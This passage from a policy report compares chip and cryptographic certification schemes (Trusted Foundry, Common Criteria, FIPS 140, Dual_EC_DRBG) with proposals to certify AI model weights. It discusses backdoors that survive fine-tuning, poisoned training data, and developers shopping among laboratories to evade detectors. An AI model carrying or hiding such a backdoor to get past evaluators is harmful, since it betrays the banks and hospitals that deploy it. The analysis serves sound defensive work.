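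The main argument for this approach is that it lets DoD use modern plants whose owners will never reorganize them around security clearances. It can also cover design, which the panel considered one of the riskiest stages, and it provides evidence about the chip itself. The GPS program had already shown that a commercial foundry could meet DoD's requirements with safeguards of this kind.

The approach also has serious weaknesses. It works only if foundries and design companies agree to share proprietary data, and DoD is too small a customer to insist. Older plants with little automation produce few useful records. Collecting data doesn't prevent uncleared staff from seeing a classified design, and analysts still have to trust that nobody falsified the records. Glum adds that DoD can accredit a supplier before production starts, whereas reviewing each part afterward could delay a weapons program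 by years.

DoD told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until the new method was "proven" to protect chips at least as well as Trusted Foundry. A congressional committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet because it is so hard to prove that any security method works. The concern was reasonable, since Trusted Foundry had never met that standard either. Coleman's panel recommended combining the two approaches, using data to check that chips are intact and clearances to protect secrets.

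Current policy does roughly that. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) still directs military services and agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. It also lets them rely on "evidence-based assurance", which it defines as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence. The use of an accredited supplier can now be one piece of that evidence, alongside test results, a chip's security features, and checks on design components bought from other companies. The heads of services and agencies can also approve other methods, which Blessing sees as another way around the requirements.

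In August 2026 the NSA published a catalog of 18 types of attack on custom chips, along with the first of three guides to countering them. The catalog covers attacks on design requirements, design software and components from outside companies, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026). The guides rate attacks by factors such as the access and resources they require. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, says the first guide calls for extra checks unless accredited suppliers do all the development and manufacturing.

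### Would a vetted training site work for models?

A government or an industry group could apply the same idea to AI by accrediting sites where developers train models. Like chipmaking, training a large model requires expensive equipment that few organizations own and produces something too complex for the buyer to inspect fully. Vetting the people and the process is therefore an obvious alternative to inspecting the product.

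A vetted training site would need to secure its building, screen its engineers and the contractors who write training examples, and prevent anyone from changing the code or data alone. It would also have to record where each dataset came from and who handled it, and sign the finished weights. Independent assessors would have to visit regularly. Attested training could supply some of those records without relying on the staff's word.

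The greatest risks might still come from outside the data center. Security clearances for everyone who works there would not stop poisoned documents on the public web from entering the training data. Training data resembles the design components that chip companies buy from others, while quantization and adapters resemble packaging and configuration. An accreditation scheme that secured only the computers would repeat the mistake that Coleman's panel identified in Trusted Foundry.

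Assessors would also have less to compare the product with. An analyst can check a chip's finished circuits against its design, but nobody designs a model's individual weights or knows in advance what they should be. Assessors could confirm that the site had followed its procedures and used the declared data, but they couldn't find an extra behavior by comparing the weights with a design.

Models have a large economic advantage over chips, because a foundry has to manufacture every chip, while anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost. A signature can then confirm that the copy is exact. If a vetted site cost $121 million a year, the same as the Trusted Foundry budget line in 2019, and 1,000 banks and hospitals split the bill equally, each would pay $121,000 a year. They could all use the same weights, so small orders would not be a problem. Laboratories could also examine as many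 copies as they liked without destroying any. But a backdoor that got past the site's controls would reach all 1,000 customers at once.

Persuading the right developers to take part would be harder. Few organizations can train a leading model. Those that give their weights away earn nothing from the banks that download them, so they have little reason to admit assessors. An ownership rule like Trusted Foundry's would exclude Chinese developers, which make the strongest open-weight models. Accrediting a site now would also provide no evidence about models that developers have already trained elsewhere.

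A vetted site could instead train its own model from scratch, but this would be very expensive and the site would risk falling behind. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023, about five years after the company stopped pursuing more advanced processes. Weapons programs can often use older chips because they keep the same design for decades. A bank choosing a model for its agents would be much less willing to accept a five-year-old one.

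A smaller version of the idea would be easier to set up. A vetted site could take a public base model, fine-tune it for a group of hospitals, quantize it and sign the result. This would protect the hospitals well against a dishonest maker of adapters or conversions. They would still have to trust the base model's developer, because any backdoor the developer had planted could survive fine-tuning and quantization.

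## What does a Common Criteria certificate cover, and why have certified products failed?

Trusted Foundry mainly vets the companies that make a chip. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software, an outside laboratory also examines the product. Governments have used the standard since about 2000 for firewalls, operating systems, smart cards and many other products. Evaluations have led vendors to fix flaws, but serious flaws have also survived evaluation, in one case about 80 times.

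### One product's path to a certificate

Suppose a company wants US agencies to use its virtual private network (VPN) on national security systems, such as those that hold classified information. A VPN lets employees reach their office network over the internet through an encrypted connection. According to *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), from the DoD Office of Inspector General, agencies must choose commercial products for these systems from a list kept by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs. Other buyers can use the list if they wish. The list had more than 250 products in March 2025, as NIAP's director reports in *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025).

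The vendor first hires one of nine commercial laboratories that NIST has accredited and NIAP has approved. Together they decide which features to test and choose a protection profile for that type of product. They also draft a security target, which defines the target of evaluation and states the vendor's security claims about it. The evaluation doesn't have to cover the whole product. If a device works as both a router and a VPN, the vendor can choose to submit just one of those functions.

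The laboratory tests the product against the profile, searches public records for known vulnerabilities and checks whether the product has them. It sends a report to NIAP, whose staff review the work, issue the certificate and add the product to the list. The laboratory also writes instructions for setting up the product in the configuration it evaluated. If a buyer turns on other features, those features may not have been tested.

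A listing means only that a product met its own security claims, not that the product is secure. That is the position of the committee that sets US policy for national security systems, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006).

### Assurance levels, profiles and mutual recognition

Common Criteria defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more design documents, analysis and testing. The levels measure how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is, so a product with modest claims can earn a high level. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of Windows that passed at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Route Fifty's *Under attack* counted 186 certified products, of which 181 were at EAL4 or below.

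Certificates are also valid across borders. The United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed in 1998 to accept one another's certificates, and 35 countries belonged to the arrangement by July 2025. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. A vendor can therefore pay for one evaluation and sell to many governments. The arrangement originally covered EAL1 to EAL4. Since a revision in 2014, it has mainly covered EAL1, EAL2 and the profiles that member countries develop together.

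Certificates based on assurance levels were hard to compare because vendors could write their own claims. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) found that on average only 14% of certified products followed any protection profile. Even databases that followed the same profile differed considerably in the security functions they covered.

The United States has since moved from levels to profiles that specify the tests for each type of product. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* describes the newer "collaborative" profiles as a response to complaints that evaluations took so long that software could be outdated by the time it was certified. Vendors, governments, laboratories and academics write these profiles together. In November 2025, one such group published new tests for network devices, *Evaluation Activities for Network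 Device cPP* (ND iTC, 2025). Fixed tests make results easier to repeat and compare, but they also let a dishonest vendor see exactly what the laboratory will look for, which would matter more for backdoors than for ordinary flaws.

### Cost and duration

In 2006, laboratories gave GAO sample figures for evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4. GAO's charts show that these cost no more than $350,000 and took no more than 25 months. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated University of Texas at Austin lecture, lists $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4.

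The laboratories' figures leave out some of the vendor's time. Laboratories start counting when the vendor signs a contract, but vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. A Cisco manager quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) said 10 to 18 months was common and that six months should be the limit. Some evaluations took much longer. NIAP's list of *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* includes an EAL2 evaluation that started in June 2005 and was expected to finish in August 2008.

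Janovsky and colleagues still put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the time at months or even years. Some evaluations are now faster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* give laboratories six months from the date a product officially enters evaluation, although they can request extensions. *Common Criteria in 2026*, from the testing company QIMA, advertises EAL4+ evaluations within four months. The plus sign means that the evaluation included some requirements beyond those of the level. Neither the Canadian deadline nor QIMA's advertisement establishes how long a typical evaluation takes.

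### What evaluations improved

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies. Eighteen had bought evaluated products, and 15 of those reported benefits. Eleven said having evaluated products available helped them decide what to buy, and nine said the process gave them thorough and accurate documentation.

NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluated product had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products, which could also benefit products that were never evaluated. In *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), an engineer who had worked on evaluations for a security company said that such schemes do make products more secure, but that the question for vendors was whether the improvement justified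 the expense.

Nobody could answer that question with data, because NIAP had not collected figures on the flaws that laboratories found or vendors fixed. Nondisclosure agreements between the laboratories and vendors were part of the reason. The average of two or three fixes therefore came from officials' accounts and didn't distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones. A vendor could also pass by removing a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

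GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting and reporting such figures, and DoD agreed. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, after NIAP spent its limited budget on reorganizing its reviews and charging vendors for them. A scheme for model weights could avoid this problem by requiring laboratories to report from the start how many models they examined, what they found and what the developers changed.

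Ten of the 18 agencies also complained that listed products were not the current versions, and seven complained that products they needed were not listed.

### Ivanti: a VPN that nobody tested as a VPN

In 2023, a laboratory evaluated two products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure is a VPN, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices can join a network. The laboratory searched public records for vulnerabilities on October 5 and 6 and finished its reports on December 15.

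On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in the products. Attackers were already using them and could get past the login, steal credentials and leave a file that gave them lasting access. On January 19, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to act. Ten days later, the NSA issued its own emergency directive for national security systems. By February 8, Ivanti had disclosed three more flaws.

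NIAP had not yet certified the products and could still have stopped the certification. It told the laboratory about the first flaws, and on February 6 the laboratory searched public records again and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. On February 8 Ivanti disclosed the fifth flaw. It issued replacement patches that day and again on February 14 because attackers were still exploiting the products. NIAP certified both products on February 23. Its officials later said they had not known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches. They had access to the NSA's directives, but no rule required them to check whether one applied to a product they were about to certify.

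The certificate for Connect Secure didn't cover its main function, the VPN. Ivanti had chosen the profile for network devices, a broad category that includes routers and firewalls, although more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had gone through a VPN profile. The list didn't make clear which features the laboratory had tested, so buyers had to work that out from long evaluation documents.

Testing Connect Secure as a VPN might not have exposed the flaws, because the laboratory looked for publicly known vulnerabilities and the flaws were not public in October 2023. But a buyer who saw a VPN on the list could reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the VPN.

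The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the problems on May 14, 2024. Both products were still on the list on July 30, 2025, more than 14 months later. NSA officials said that NIAP had no policy for removing a certified product, although NIAP's own manual said its director would withdraw a certificate if evidence conclusively showed that the product no longer met the criteria. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in 2024 but kept newer versions, certified in June 2025, on the list. The inspector general's office asked NIAP to explain what it would do about those.

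### ROCA and EUCLEAK: flaws that passed repeated evaluations

Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, laptops and login tokens. In October 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published a flaw called ROCA in the code these chips used to create RSA keys, a common type of cryptographic key. An RSA key is made from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, and it should be infeasible to work out the primes from it. Infineon's code chose primes with a structure that made this practical for common key lengths. An attacker needed only the public key, and every RSA key that an affected chip had generated was vulnerable, as Rapid7 (2017) reports.

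The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page. The security company RSA, in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), notes that the smart card chip was certified at EAL5+ and the version for computers at EAL4+. Weak keys encrypt and sign just as strong ones do, so checking that the keys worked would not have revealed the flaw. An evaluator would have had to study how the code chose its primes or look for patterns across many keys.

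After researchers found the flaw, it was still hard to work out which products had it. In June 2017, before the public announcement, an Austrian health technology provider sent an incident report to all EU members. The report named two affected products and their manufacturer, but not Infineon. Estonia didn't realize that its national identity cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. The cards contained a different certified chip that used the same code. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

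In September 2024, the security researcher Thomas Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic code. To sign a message with the ECDSA method, the chip picks a fresh secret number and does a calculation with it. The time this took depended on the number. An attacker with physical access to the chip could measure its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, calculate the private key and clone the device. The affected products included YubiKey 5 login tokens with firmware older than 5.7, according to SC Media.

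The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. In a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), the discoverers estimate that the vulnerable chips and code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Some were at the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis, which are meant to show that a chip can resist skilled attackers. Just under 30 reviews of later changes also missed the flaw. The laboratories had some excuse, because the leak was hard to see. A client had asked Kondziela's company to reproduce the attack, and Kondziela calls the leak subtle in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025).

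The 80 evaluations were probably not independent chances to find the flaw. *Chain of trust* (2024) explains that vendors build smart cards from several certified layers to reuse components and reduce costs. A laboratory that evaluates a card can rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it, and the card then inherits any flaw the earlier evaluation missed. Open-weight models are similarly layered, since developers may build thousands of fine-tunes on one base model. If laboratories accepted the base model's certificate each time, many certified derivatives might depend on one evaluation.

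There is no evidence that anyone planted either of these flaws. Laboratories missed them even though evaluators at these levels can study design documents and source code. Evaluators would have neither for behavior stored in weights. A deliberately hidden backdoor would be even harder to find.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues, also at Masaryk University, tested this across the whole scheme. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to known vulnerabilities in a US government database. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. They found that 362 certified products had at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after certification and 41% before it. Vendors may have patched some of the older ones in the certified version, but this is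 often unclear from the public documents.

The researchers then compared each product's assurance level with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, so products with higher levels had about as many as the others. The correlation with severity was −0.28, so vulnerabilities tended to be less severe at higher levels. The requirement most directly concerned with finding vulnerabilities correlated slightly more strongly with severity, at −0.34.

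This is modest evidence for stricter evaluation. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings, and part of the correlation could reflect the kinds of products that vendors submit at higher levels. The analysis also left out smart cards, because their makers seldom report flaws to the database, so it can't show whether high levels helped with products like Infineon's.

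A scheme for weights could measure its laboratories more directly. The scheme owner could plant backdoors in some models, mix them with clean ones and record how many of each a laboratory identified correctly, much as NIST tested detectors in the TrojAI program. If a more expensive evaluation level didn't catch more backdoors, buyers would have no reason to pay for it.

### Causes, reforms and equivalents for weights

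**The vendor chooses the scope**, as Ivanti did when it chose its profile. In another example, Norway certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers could never connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably didn't test the camera's network connection, and they mention anecdotal evidence that vendors narrow the scope on purpose to avoid fixing vulnerabilities.

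In February 2025, after the inspector general's office raised the Ivanti case, NIAP began requiring vendors to choose a profile that covers a product's core feature. It also promised that by February 2026 its list would show which features a laboratory had and had not tested.

A model developer could narrow the scope in the same way. It might submit a model for evaluation as a chatbot without tools, then advertise the certificate to banks that want an agent to make payments. Or it might submit the original weights when most customers run a 4-bit copy. A useful certificate would have to state prominently which tools, languages, adapters and levels of precision the laboratory did not test.

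**The vendor pays the laboratory.** Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that some vendors bargained with their laboratory over the results and took the product to a competing laboratory if the first wouldn't agree. Janovsky and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, made worse by secrecy. Laboratories often keep their methods and results confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The same laboratory also usually performs any re-evaluations.

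NIST reviews US laboratories every year, NIAP checks their reports, and profiles with fixed tests leave a laboratory less room to be lenient. Nothing published about Ivanti, ROCA or EUCLEAK shows that a laboratory deliberately favored its customer. But vendors still pay the laboratories, which therefore still have an interest in keeping them happy.

A developer of backdoored weights could take them to one laboratory after another until it found one whose detector missed the backdoor. Honest developers would also have reason to shop around, to avoid laboratories with many false alarms, and that could push laboratories to set their detectors' thresholds so high that they miss real backdoors. A certification scheme could discourage shopping around by publishing every attempt, including the failures. Open weights have an advantage over a proprietary chip or VPN because anyone can download the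 same files and, if the laboratory publishes its tests, repeat them.

**The certificate applies to one specific version of a product.** A security patch can take the product out of its certified configuration, so buyers may have to choose between the certified version and the patched one. (FIPS 140, the US validation scheme for cryptographic products, creates a similar problem.) Vendors can ask for a review of the changes alone, but when Kaluvuri and colleagues examined certificates, only 22% of products had had such a review. These reviews can also be slow or superficial. Janovsky and colleagues found one that covered fixes for three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was first certified. In another, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and updated the instructions so that users would keep it switched off.

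Reviewing only the changes would be harder for weights than for conventional software. A programmer can often show that a patch affects only one part of a program, but a short fine-tune can alter every weight and change the model's behavior on inputs unrelated to the new training. The safe rule would be to treat each fine-tune as a new product, which would be expensive for a hospital that retrains its model every few months. A deployer that doesn't retrain can keep the same weights for years and confirm with a hash that nothing has changed. Even then, the evaluation would become outdated, because researchers keep finding new kinds of backdoors and better ways to detect them.

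**Withdrawal is slow.** In 2025, NIAP changed its rules so that it can remove a product without notice if the vendor fails to report a vulnerability or a government directive requires removal. It also agreed to search for new vulnerabilities between the end of testing and certification, check for directives that ban a product, and publish its reasons when it removes one.

The European Union's own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which replaced its members' national schemes in 2025, imposes similar duties. Vendors with an EUCC certificate must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyze how these affect the product and report the results, and the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. These rules address the delays in the Ivanti case more directly than the old ones did. They don't change who pays for evaluations. Commercial laboratories such as QIMA's carry out the evaluations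 and also sell vendors help preparing for them.

For weights, the equivalent emergency would be a researcher publishing the trigger for a backdoor in a certified model. The scheme would have to immediately suspend the certificates of that model and all fine-tunes and quantized copies made from it. Estonia's experience suggests that this would fail without a reliable record of which products contain which components. The scheme would also have trouble warning users, because nobody keeps a complete list of who has downloaded an open model. Janovsky and colleagues suggest automatically checking whether a certificate is still valid, as web browsers can for websites. Each time a bank's software loads a model, it could look up the file's hash in a public register and block the payments agent from starting if the certificate has been suspended.

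## What does FIPS 140 validation cover, and what has it missed?

FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic products, is much narrower than Common Criteria, which covers products as different as firewalls and smart cards. For part of the FIPS 140 testing, the tester knows the correct answer in advance. Validated products have still failed, and one approved algorithm probably contained a planted weakness.

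NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation program, which began in 1995. US federal agencies that need to encrypt data must use validated products. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with anything else counts as unprotected plaintext.

### What the certificate covers

FIPS 140 validation covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it or creates keys. A module may be only a small part of the product a customer buys. The vendor defines a boundary around the module, and the certificate doesn't cover anything outside it. Jason Lawlor of Lightship Security, one of the testing laboratories, advises vendors in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025) to choose the "smallest usable boundary", because a larger one earns no extra credit.

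The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no special physical protection, so ordinary software can qualify. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals, and requires operators to authenticate. At Level 3, the module must also respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use abnormal voltages or temperatures. The higher levels mostly address attackers who get hold of the device, and they provide little evidence that its designers were honest.

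The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs written in Go, received a Level 1 certificate in April 2026. NIST's *Certificate #5247* lists the algorithms it covers and an expiry date five years later. It also includes the caveat that there is "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates. A module can't guarantee that its keys are hard to guess if its randomness comes from outside its boundary, from the computer it runs on.

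NIST's *Validated Modules* states that the standard has no requirements about a module's supply chain or its supplier's reliability, reputation or ownership, so nobody assesses them during validation. When Congress restricted federal agencies' dealings with certain companies in 2018, NIST responded that it would still validate modules from any company in any country, although agencies might not be allowed to buy them (*Archived Notices*). One company named in the law, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, had a module in NIST's review queue in November 2026. Trusted Foundry takes nearly the opposite approach, vetting the supplier but not the finished chip.

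### Tests with known answers

The first stage of validation tests the algorithms. For each approved algorithm, NIST specifies what output every input must produce. For example, the hash function SHA-256 must return a value that begins with ba7816bf when given the text "abc". In a known-answer test, a NIST server supplies inputs, the vendor's software returns its outputs, and the server compares them with the correct ones. After setting this up, a vendor can repeat the test automatically for each release.

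These tests are good at finding accidental errors, because most mistakes in implementing a cryptographic algorithm affect nearly every output. SHA-256, for example, puts each block of input through 64 rounds of scrambling, and every round influences the whole result, so a mistake in one round makes almost every output wrong. A limited set of tests can miss errors that affect few outputs, such as a mishandled carry in arithmetic on very large numbers.

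Known-answer tests are much worse at finding a deliberate trigger. A dishonest programmer could write an encryption routine that leaks its key only when a message begins with one particular 128-bit value. A random test would have a 1 in 2^128 chance of using that value. But the laboratory also reviews the module's source code, where a reviewer could see the instruction that checks for the value. A cautious buyer could also run software from two unrelated vendors and compare every output, because two correct implementations of the same hash function always produce the same output for the same input.

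A language model has no such specification. Two good models will summarize the same discharge letter in different words, and a doctor might accept both summaries. Experts can agree in advance on the answers to some questions, such as the maximum dose of a drug, and a tester can check the model's answers against theirs. But those results are only a sample of the model's behavior, and there is no source code to review for the rest.

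Known-answer tests could still check that a deployer's copy of a model works as its developer intended. The developer could publish the scores the model calculates for a few hundred prompts, and a bank could confirm that its own system reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. This would catch a damaged file or a badly faulty conversion. But like a signature check, it would not reveal a backdoor in the developer's original model.

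### From the laboratory to the certificate

After the algorithm tests, a product must go through a second stage to be validated. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, of which Lawlor counted 23 worldwide in October 2025, and gives it the module, its design documents and its source code. The vendor also has to freeze the code so the laboratory can test a fixed version. The laboratory checks how the module controls access, handles keys and tests itself, and the module's source of randomness is evaluated separately. For a typical Level 1 module, the testing itself takes two to four months.

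The laboratory then sends the government its evidence and a signed letter recommending validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, officials collect the fee, make a quick check for problems and put the module in line for a full review. Reviewers check the laboratory's evidence, normally without testing the module themselves, and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more testing or supply more documents. NIST issues the certificate when both sides have settled every comment.

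### Fees and waiting times

NIST's fee for reviewing a new Level 1 module rose from $6,000 in 2016 to $8,000 in 2018, $10,000 at the end of 2021 and $14,000 in 2024. According to NIST, the fee has been $16,000 since 2025, and the fee for a Level 4 module is $19,000. Laboratories charge separately, and usually far more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can easily exceed $200,000, including consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. That estimate is for hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys, so simple software may cost less to validate.

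The longest delays came after the program moved from FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the standard, to FIPS 140-3. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation was taking 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024. Only 19 modules had completed validation when Corsec wrote. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors with validation, took its figures from an Amazon project that monitored the queue.

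In 2024 the program offered interim certificates to shorten the queue. A vendor could choose one if its laboratory had submitted the module before January 2024 and then signed a checklist of requirements. Officials checked that the submission was complete instead of reviewing it fully. The certificate was marked as interim and lasted two years instead of five, but the vendor could extend it by submitting more documents for review. The testing laboratory atsec, in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), describes these certificates as offering "reduced assurance" because the review was less rigorous.

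The program stopped accepting interim submissions in December 2024 and planned to start 2025 with 24 full reviews a month. But in October 2025, Lawlor judged that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened waiting times. He estimated that a typical Level 1 validation took about a year and that the program had only about 15 staff. Officials had told laboratories that they expected to clear the queue by mid-2026.

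More modules were in government review that summer than in September 2025, but the number has since fallen:

| Date | In government review | In laboratory testing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 236 | 243 |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 |
| Late November 2026 | 181 | 226 |

The September 2025 figures come from Lawlor, and the July 2026 figures come from FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The latest figures come from NIST's lists, including its list of modules in testing. The number of modules in review fell by more than a third between July and November.

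Most modules now also seem to reach a reviewer sooner. Of the 172 modules that NIST named on November 30, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had been waiting for less than five weeks. An Amazon module that was already waiting in May 2025 didn't reach a reviewer until April 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page that tracks the queue. By contrast, the software company SafeLogic submitted a module in May 2026 and was exchanging comments with reviewers by mid-November.

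The queue mattered more than usual in 2026 because all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a "historical" list after September 21. Agencies can keep using historical modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but they should not put them in new ones. They must stop using a module if NIST revokes its certificate. In July, FedRAMP told cloud providers whose replacement modules were still in the queue that they could switch to a different validated module, keep the old one, or adopt the new one before its certificate arrived. It said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here." Providers that kept the old module or adopted the new one early would have to record that choice as an open vulnerability.

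NIST is now automating more of the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that immediately notifies a laboratory if its submission is incomplete and puts the evidence into a form that computers can check. NIST has been adding this system to the live program this year. People will still review each submission to make sure it makes sense as a whole.

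### Dual_EC_DRBG: an approved algorithm with a probable backdoor

Encryption keys are only secret if nobody can predict the random numbers used to make them. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating such numbers that the NSA had promoted. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. At each step it calculates

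new state: t = x(s·P)

output: x(t·Q), without its first 16 bits

where x means the first coordinate of a point.

This is secure only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose whoever chose them started with a secret number d and set P = d·Q. An attacker who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which takes a computer very little time. One of them gives the point t·Q. The attacker multiplies that point by d:

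d·(t·Q) = t·(d·Q) = t·P

The first coordinate of t·P is the generator's next state. From then on, the attacker can predict every number the generator produces and any keys made from them. Calculating d from P and Q is infeasible for everyone else, so the weakness works like the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which only the holder of a secret key can use.

Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007, without alleging that anyone had planted a backdoor. In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the algorithm that month and removed it from the standard in 2015. Nobody has published d, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA had it, but cryptographers widely believe it did.

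Known-answer testing could not have exposed the weakness, because a generator that used the suspect constants produced the output that the standard specified. The standard described how to create new constants, which would have removed the danger. But Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project, which makes widely used free encryption software, reported in December 2013 that FIPS 140 validation required modules to use the published ones.

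Marquess also announced that OpenSSL's validated module contained a bug that made its version of Dual_EC_DRBG fail whenever a program tried to use it, even though it had passed the required tests. The project decided not to fix the bug because the algorithm was already discredited and changing a validated module was expensive.

A planted weakness can also be exploited by people who did not plant it, as later happened with the same design in a different product. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that its firewalls contained unauthorized code. Juniper had used its own version of Q, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced it in 2012, probably with one whose secret number the intruder knew.

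For model weights, the closest equivalent would be a scheme that approved certain base models and required hospitals to build on them. If one of those models had a backdoor, every hospital that followed the rules could inherit it. Publishing the Dual_EC_DRBG standard in full helped outsiders find the problem within about a year, but NIST took another six years to advise against the algorithm. A base model's weights would also be much harder for outsiders to analyze than Dual_EC_DRBG's two constants and short formula.

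### Encrypted drives that opened with one code

In January 2010, the German security company SySS revealed that it could open several encrypted USB drives without the password. The drives, sold by Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation and used AES, a strong and approved encryption method.

The fault was in how the drives checked passwords. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive an unlock code. That code was always the same. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send it whatever password was entered, so anyone who found a lost drive could read its contents within moments. Kingston recalled the affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

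NIST initially attributed the fault to the software that authorized decryption, not to the module it had certified. If that was right, the certificate was accurate but of little use to people who had bought the drives to keep strangers out of their files, because it did not cover the software that controlled access.

An agent built on certified weights could fail in the same way. A bank might buy it because the model is certified, even though the evaluation never covered the software that turns the model's output into payments.

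### YubiKeys with predictable random numbers

In June 2019, the security company Yubico disclosed a flaw in the YubiKey FIPS Series, a version of its login tokens for government users and others who need validated products. Each time a token powered up, it ran the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires. The tests left predictable data in the memory that held random numbers, and the token then used some of that data for its first real operations.

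The damage was limited when the token made RSA keys, because up to 80 of at least 2,048 bits could be predictable. The risk was greater for ECDSA signatures, where up to 80 of the 256 bits in each signature's secret number could be static. An attacker who collected several such signatures might have been able to calculate the private key.

Yubico's ordinary tokens didn't have this flaw, so customers who chose the validated version for its extra assurance got the less secure product. Like the Infineon chips affected by ROCA, the faulty tokens appeared to work normally. Their algorithms were correct, and the problem arose only from the order in which the token ran its self-tests and its normal operations. A laboratory that tested a model and its surrounding software separately could miss a similar fault.

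Yubico itself found the flaw in March 2019, had a corrected version validated by the end of April, and then offered customers replacement tokens. Few vendors have had a fix validated so quickly.

### When a security fix invalidates the certificate

As under Common Criteria, a vendor that fixes a security flaw then has a version the laboratory never tested. NIST describes this as a dilemma for federal users, who are supposed to install patches promptly and use only validated cryptography. The program has a cheaper procedure for security fixes, with a NIST fee of $2,500, but the vendor still has to go through its laboratory and wait for approval.

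Even when no urgent fix is needed, the validated version soon falls behind. The Go module's April 2026 certificate covered version 1.0.0, which had been in the review queue since at least May 2025. By the time the certificate arrived, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), the module's maker had already submitted version 1.26.0, which had new algorithms and its own validated source of randomness but was not yet certified.

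For cloud services, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with a known vulnerability. Providers can use an "update stream", which supplies the latest fixes whether or not they are validated, or a stream of validated versions only. FedRAMP encourages them to use the update stream and requires them to keep evidence that each new major version was submitted for validation within six months of release. A provider can still keep the older certified version if that is less risky, for instance because other safeguards already block the known attack.

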